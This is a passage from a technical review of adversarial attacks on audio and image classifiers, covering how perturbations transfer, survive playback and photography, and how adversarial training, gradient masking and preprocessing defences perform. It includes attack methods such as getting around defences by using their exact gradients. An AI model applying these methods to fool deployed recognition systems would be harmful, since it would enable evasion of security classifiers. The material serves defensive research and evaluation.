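*Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports similar evidence from networks that remove noise from speech. Perturbations hidden below the threshold of hearing generally did not transfer, even between three trained versions of the same network. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which audible perturbations did transfer. The low transfer rates Subramanian and colleagues found for sound events also came from quiet attacks (DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner), not FGSM.

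Loudness could explain some or all of FGSM's advantage over plain iteration on ImageNet and in Travers and colleagues' test, because those comparisons matched ε but not RMS. Koerich and colleagues' test of transfer to a waveform network has the same problem, since the FGSM noise was measurably louder. Loudness can't explain why PGD transferred better in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where PGD's steps and budget allowed no larger a perturbation than FGSM's. The audio evidence doesn't establish that taking only one step helps transfer when the noise is equally loud.

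But loud, confident examples don't always transfer well. *SoK* (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps against nine speech-to-text models, with the perturbation limited to 5%, to produce confident examples, and these still transferred badly. An exact transcript is much harder to produce than any wrong label, so this result probably understates how well attacks on single-label classifiers transfer.

### What playback does to a perturbation

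A simple model of playback is

$$z = h * x + h * \delta + v$$

where z is the recording that reaches the classifier, v is background noise, and h is the combined response of the loudspeaker, room and microphone. The asterisk means convolution, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and earlier ones.

*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) states that the hardware's frequency response, static interference and environmental noise degrade fine perturbations. For example, a small loudspeaker reproduces little bass, so any part of the perturbation at those frequencies is mostly lost.

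Echoes add delayed copies of the sound, including the perturbation. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at 16,000 samples per second. FGSM chose the signs of the delayed perturbation for other samples, so it may raise or lower the loss. Long echoes spread it over many spectrogram windows.

Background noise affects quiet cells most. Suppose the attack raises a cell's magnitude from 0.01 to 0.1, an increase of 20 dB. If the room adds unrelated noise with a magnitude of 0.3, the energies add, and the same attack raises the cell only from about 0.300 to 0.316, an increase of less than 0.5 dB. On a classifier that is linear in the waveform, the same noise would add random variation to the score but leave the effect of the perturbation intact.

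A time shift changes which samples fall into each window. In the genre classifier, successive windows start 256 samples apart, so after a shift the nearest window can be misaligned by up to 128 samples, or about 6 milliseconds. A larger problem is that the system may cut the audio into five-second segments at different points, and the attacker never computed gradients for those segments.

Lossy audio compression saves space by storing details that listeners would hardly notice less accurately. A quiet perturbation consists largely of such details.

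A literature search found no measurements of how much echo, time shifts or audio compression weaken an FGSM perturbation on an audio classifier.

### Photographs of attacked images

In the best-known physical test, from the paper that introduced BIM, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked ImageNet photographs, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped the pictures automatically and classified them again. They did not adapt the attacks to the camera.

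"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" reports a destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after the images are printed and photographed. One set of tests used 102 randomly chosen images per setting. Another used only images that the network had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing.

| ε in grey levels | FGSM, random images | BIM, random images | FGSM, confident errors | BIM, confident errors |
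|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 5.1% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 14.6% | 64.7% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 32.4% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 49.5% | 80.8% |

FGSM examples survived being photographed better than BIM examples at every perturbation size. Selecting only examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence helped FGSM but made BIM's examples more fragile, which suggests that BIM had reached high confidence through fine adjustments that the camera destroyed.

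FGSM's lower destruction rate doesn't always make it more damaging than BIM, because BIM starts with more successes. At ε = 16, FGSM lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points relative to photographs of clean images, and BIM lowered it by 24. At ε = 8, both lowered it by about 22 points. At smaller budgets, FGSM lowered it by only three or four points more than BIM, which is within the uncertainty of samples this small. FGSM had a clear practical advantage only at the largest budget. Its perturbations were also coarser, so the effects of loudness and the number of steps again can't be separated.

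Kurakin and colleagues also used a computer to apply one distortion at a time to adversarial images made at ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast, which is roughly comparable to changing the volume of audio, undid less than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% for iterative attacks. FGSM was the most robust attack overall.

Those photographs were taken from roughly straight in front of the page. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) found that changing the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks. The distance between loudspeaker and microphone could matter in a similar way, because it changes the balance between direct sound, echoes and noise.

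### Attacks played through loudspeakers

The same search found no published test of FGSM audio played through a loudspeaker to a classifier. The photographs suggest that FGSM might survive playback better than an iterative attack at the same ε. But FGSM would often be the weaker attack before playback. For example, the speaker-recognition network of Bhattacharya and colleagues stayed over 90% accurate under FGSM even without playback.

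Results for other attacks vary widely. Carlini and Wagner report that their speech-to-text examples stopped working when played over the air. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) reports that its attack, FakeBob, had success rates of at least 75% against speaker recognition for every pair of loudspeaker and microphone tested. FakeBob queries the target system, so it differs from FGSM in more than the number of steps. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025), which covers publications up to March 2026, concludes that adversarial perturbations often fail over the air.

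*AdvSV* (2023), a collection of played-back attacks on speaker verification, combines playback with transfer. PGD examples succeeded much less often on other networks than on the one they were made on, and better loudspeakers and phones raised the success rates. Against an x-vector system, PGD examples made on a single network succeeded 7.4% to 56.9% of the time, depending on the setting, while examples made on several networks at once succeeded 55.5% to 71.9% of the time.

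## Training against the attack and false signs of robustness

The obvious defence against FGSM is to train the network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. A network trained this way usually scores well under FGSM, but a slightly different attack can still defeat it.

### The 2014 training objective

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with a weighted average of the loss on the clean input and the loss on its FGSM version:

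$$\tilde{J} = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\left(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y\right)$$

They set α to 0.5, so the two losses count equally. Each update changes the weights, so the training program keeps making new attacked inputs against the current weights.

Training with FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 on MNIST digits cut the maxout network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. Training with +ε or −ε added to each pixel at random hardly helped, leaving an error of 86.2% on FGSM examples. When the FGSM-trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

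Surviving FGSM is real evidence of robustness for logistic regression, because no perturbation within the budget is worse. Many deep networks also survive FGSM without any special training, but this is not real evidence that they are robust. Joshi and colleagues attacked the waveform input of five undefended speaker recognition networks at ε = 0.01. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 95.6% under FGSM but was at most 0.2% under BIM.

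FGSM-style training can widen this gap. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs, replacing half of each batch with attacked versions. Their attack took one step toward the class that the network considered least likely. These are the accuracies at ε = 16 grey levels:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
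| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative, toward the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The training nearly eliminated the damage from a single step, but accuracy under iterative attacks barely changed.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it classified 86.2% to 88.7% of attacked photographs correctly, depending on ε, but only 76.6% of clean ones.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the signs of the perturbation depend on that label. If the attacker uses a linear classifier to separate real speech from synthetic speech, the perturbation for a real clip is the exact opposite of the one for a synthetic clip. A second network could learn to distinguish the two perturbations and infer the label from them.

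The pattern is easy to detect even when each change is small. If each of the 27,584 cells is multiplied by its sign in the pattern and the results are added up, a perturbation with ε = 0.05 contributes +1,379 or −1,379 to the total. If the clean cells were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they would typically contribute only about 166, so the sign of the total would almost always reveal the label.

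Kurakin and colleagues say that a label has leaked when the network correctly classifies an input attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same input attacked without it. Label leaking also occurred in the 2014 MNIST network, but on only 79 of 10,000 digits at ε = 0.3. The effect disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend testing with the network's predicted label instead of the true one. This makes little difference when the network is accurate. If the network classifies 98% of clean clips correctly, the two labels match on those clips and FGSM produces the same perturbation with either one, so an iterative attack is a better check.

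The predicted label also works poorly in training. Networks trained with it were 40.0% accurate under ordinary FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training. Training with a step toward a random class or the least likely class gave about 72% accuracy.

### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways that training can lower the loss on FGSM inputs. The network can become robust to every perturbation within the budget, or its loss can become so curved near clean inputs that the gradient there leads FGSM to harmless perturbations. Both solutions give a low training loss, so minimizing that loss does not favor the robust one.

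Suppose the attacker can change a single input by up to 1 in either direction. The slope of the loss with respect to that input is −1 within 0.1 of its clean value and 2 everywhere else. FGSM uses the slope at the clean value, so it lowers the input by 1, which reduces the loss by 1.7. Raising the input by 1 would have increased the loss by 1.7. BIM with steps of 0.25 also fails. Its first step lowers the input by 0.25, where the slope is 2, so its second step returns the input to the clean value, and the two steps then repeat.

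Tramèr and colleagues escape such spots by taking a random step before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(r), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'} J(\theta, x', y)\right)$$

Here r is random noise, and α is now the length of the random step. In the example, a random step lands at 0.5, where the slope is 2, and the second step then reaches the best perturbation.

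They tested this on Kurakin and colleagues' trained network and on an Inception ResNet v2 trained in the same way. The table shows error rates under attacks that aim for the least likely class, with ε = 16 grey levels and a random step of half that size.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
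| Inception v3, single-step training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary training | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the attack still computed only one gradient and stayed within the same budget. It also caused more errors than two gradient steps did, so for this network, a random direction was more useful to the attack than the gradient at the clean photograph.

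The gradient hadn't vanished, since its average length was 0.17 in the trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one. But the one-step perturbation barely resembled the one from an iterative attack. Their average cosine similarity was 0.02, compared with 0.13 in the ordinary network.

Single-step images made on another network, Inception v4, also fooled the trained Inception v3 more often (36.3%) than images made with its own gradients (26.6%). An attacker without access to the network could therefore do better than one who used its gradients naively. The 2014 maxout network had a weak version of the same problem, with an error of 19.6% on examples transferred from the original network and 17.9% on examples made with its own gradients.

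Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, trains a network partly on attacked inputs made using other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network in training can't weaken those attacks by changing the shape of its own loss. For Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the error under the worst of 20 transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error on clean photographs rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. Error rates stayed about the same when attackers had the network's gradients and used a random first step or an iterative attack.

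### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also start well and fail later. The network's accuracy rises under both FGSM and PGD for a while, then collapses under PGD but stays high under FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and anyone who tracks only accuracy under FGSM will miss it.

FGSM always moves the input to the edge of the perturbation budget, so the loss is never evaluated during training at points between the clean input and that edge. The network can classify both ends of the step correctly and still misclassify a point halfway along it. PGD takes smaller steps and can stop at any of the points in between.

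Adding a random first step to the training attack doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network for 100 epochs on examples from their random-step attack. The network correctly classified over 90% of examples from that attack, but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD. They report only the final accuracies, which are consistent with a collapse but don't show when it happened.

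A training program can catch a collapse by running a short PGD attack on a few batches after every epoch and keeping the weights from before the accuracy fell. Training on PGD examples addresses the cause more directly, and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard approach for images. Its main drawback is the computation needed for the extra gradients. It can also fail on large problems. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on iterative examples on ImageNet and gained no robustness.

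### Environmental sounds

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues trained six image networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-56, on FGSM versions of spectrograms from ESC-50 (2,000 recordings) and UrbanSound8K (8,732 recordings). They tested the networks against two versions of BIM, a saliency-map attack, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and an attack that estimates gradients by querying the classifier.

Testing with other attacks was sensible, because a high score under FGSM could have come from label leaking. These attacks still reached a fooling score above 0.9 on every network when nothing limited the perturbation. The average perturbation they needed was 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as before the training, an increase of about 3 to 9 dB. With the perturbation's Euclidean length capped at 3, fooling scores on the trained networks averaged 0.49 to 0.59.

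The ImageNet results contradict the paper's description of FGSM training as a defence that doesn't obscure gradients. Some of the increase in perturbation size may therefore come from attacks that failed to find smaller perturbations, not from greater robustness. Repeating the attacks from random starts would help to separate the two explanations.

Accuracy on clean clips fell by 7% to 29%, although the paper is unclear about whether these are percentage points. The training formula may have contributed, because it sets α to 0 and so counts only the loss on attacked spectrograms, even though the text describes adding them to the clean ones. Other audio results are mixed. Kereliuk and colleagues found that training on single-step examples did not help their music classifiers, while Dettmer and colleagues found that training on filter perturbations did help.

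### Speaker recognition

On their 40-speaker task, Joshi and colleagues compared adversarial training with four defences that process the recording before the network classifies it.

After FGSM training at a fixed ε of 0.01, the network was 95.8% accurate under FGSM at that budget, but only 71.9% accurate on clean speech and 30.6% under BIM. The gap between FGSM and clean accuracy was wider after training at ε = 0.1, with 96.1% under FGSM and 46.4% on clean speech. Joshi and colleagues say the network overfitted to the attack. This looks very much like label leaking, although they didn't test for it.

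Drawing ε at random between 0 and 0.01 for each update raised clean accuracy to 89.1%. Kurakin and colleagues also recommend choosing ε at random, because the networks they trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value.

FGSM training gave real protection against quiet attacks. Under BIM at ε = 0.001, a network trained with FGSM at the same budget identified 80.9% of recordings correctly, compared with 2.3% for the undefended network and 90.3% for one trained with PGD.

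The other defences work as follows:

- Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the waveform before classification, to drown out the perturbation. The noise here had a standard deviation of 0.2, four times the RMS of speech at 0.05, and Joshi and colleagues had trained the network to cope with it.
- Defense-GAN searches for the spectrogram that a generative network could have produced and that best matches the input, then averages the two.
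- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the spectrogram into a short code and rebuilds it, which should discard small perturbations.
- A neural vocoder rebuilds the waveform from its log-mel spectrogram.

An attacker who knows about a defence can include it in the gradient calculation. The attacker can compute exact gradients by backpropagating through both the defence and the classifier, or approximate them by running the defence normally and substituting a simpler function for it in the backward pass. Joshi and colleagues used the approximate method against Defense-GAN, treating its output as equal to its input in the backward pass.

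| Defence | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.001 | BIM, ε = 0.001 | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | BIM, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 90.0% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| FGSM training, random ε up to 0.01 | 89.1% | 88.3% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 24.5% |
| PGD training, random ε up to 0.01 | 75.5% | 75.3% | 72.7% | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Smoothing | 98.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Defense-GAN, approximate gradients | 95.9% | 84.2% | 23.6% | 81.9% | 2.8% |
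| VAE, exact gradients | 99.4% | 94.1% | 35.3% | 94.2% | 1.3% |
| Vocoder, approximate gradients | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Vocoder, exact gradients | 97.0% | 95.8% | 36.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| Smoothing, then vocoder, exact gradients | 95.8% | 95.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 86.7% |

With the vocoder, accuracy under BIM at ε = 0.01 fell from 99.5% to 0.8% when the attacker used the vocoder's exact gradients. Testing with FGSM barely revealed this weakness, because accuracy under FGSM was still 93.6% with exact gradients.

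Joshi and colleagues recommend smoothing followed by the vocoder. But smoothing alone did better against an attacker with exact gradients at ε = 0.01, with 97.7% accuracy compared with 86.7% for the combination. Both defenses failed under louder attacks, with accuracy falling to 18.9% for smoothing alone and 14.4% for the combination at ε = 0.1. Smoothing may also be weaker than it looks, because its gradient changes with every draw of the noise, and an attacker who averages the gradient over many draws could get a more reliable direction.

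Systems that decide whether two recordings have the same speaker were much harder to protect. Smoothing and the vocoder together cut the equal error rate under BIM at ε = 0.001 from 50% to 27.9%, but raised it on clean speech from 2.2% to 21.3%.

### Attacks on the training data

In federated learning, several participants each train a copy of a network on their own recordings and send the resulting weights to a server, which averages them. Peechara and Sahay study malicious participants who use FGSM or PGD to perturb their training clips, which damages the shared network through the averaged weights. They then test that network on clean clips, so their accuracies measure how well it learned, not how well it withstands an attack after training.

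Half of the participants were attackers, who trained on FGSM inputs with correct labels, as in FGSM training, but used only attacked clips. This reduced clean accuracy, as did Joshi and colleagues' FGSM training. Peechara and Sahay didn't test whether the shared network had become more robust to FGSM.

Their defence, REVERB-FL, moves about 5% of the data to the server before training begins. The server trains on this reserve first and again after every round of averaging, with or without adding attacked versions of the clips. On AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits, the table gives average clean accuracies over ten splits of the data when the attackers used FGSM with ε = 0.02:

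| Training | Accuracy on clean clips |
|---|---|
| Averaging only | 82.1% |
| Deep SVDD, which looks for abnormal weights | 93.1% |
| REVERB-FL, clean reserve | 96.3% |
| REVERB-FL, reserve with FGSM clips | 96.5% |
| REVERB-FL, reserve with PGD clips | 96.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from retraining on clean data. Adding attacked clips changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, less than the variation between splits. A control network trained on the reserve alone would have shown how much the other participants still contributed.

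Attacked clips seemed to help more on UrbanSound8K. When the attackers used PGD, accuracy was 53.6% with plain averaging, 60.6% with a clean reserve and 68.0% with PGD clips in the reserve. But these tests were not repeated on different splits, and results could vary considerably. For example, with unevenly distributed AudioMNIST data and FGSM attackers, plain averaging scored 94.2% in a single run but averaged 79.9% over ten splits.

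PGD did about as much harm as FGSM when the participants had similar data and the server had no defence. On AudioMNIST, the single-run accuracies were 85.1% and 84.9%. PGD raises the loss on a clip under the current weights, which may not be the best way to damage the final trained weights. Peechara and Sahay did not test an attacker who designs perturbations to survive the server's retraining.

### What a sound evaluation includes

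A test of a finished classifier should include an iterative attack with several random starts. In the one-input example, BIM started from the clean input never succeeds, while a random start has at least a 45% chance of reaching the best perturbation. Testers should also increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and count a clip as correct only if it survives every attack, as Mousavi and colleagues do.

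The test should cover several budgets. Every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so accuracy under a good attack can't rise with ε. But the accuracy of Joshi and colleagues' network trained with FGSM at ε = 0.1 rose under BIM, from 22.2% at ε = 0.01 to 37.5% at 0.1 and 42.2% at 0.2. The attacks at the larger budgets therefore missed perturbations that BIM had found at the smallest one.

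If the system includes a defence, the simulated attacker should know about it and use its exact gradients where possible. Testers should also try adversarial examples made on other networks. If those do more damage than attacks that use the target's own gradients, the target's gradients are probably misleading.

Finally, an iterative attack should do at least as much damage as FGSM at the same ε. Joshi and colleagues' vocoder fails this check when the attacker uses approximate gradients. At ε = 0.1, accuracy was 86.6% under FGSM and 97.2% under BIM, which should have raised doubts about BIM's gradients. With exact gradients, BIM lowered accuracy to 0.8%.
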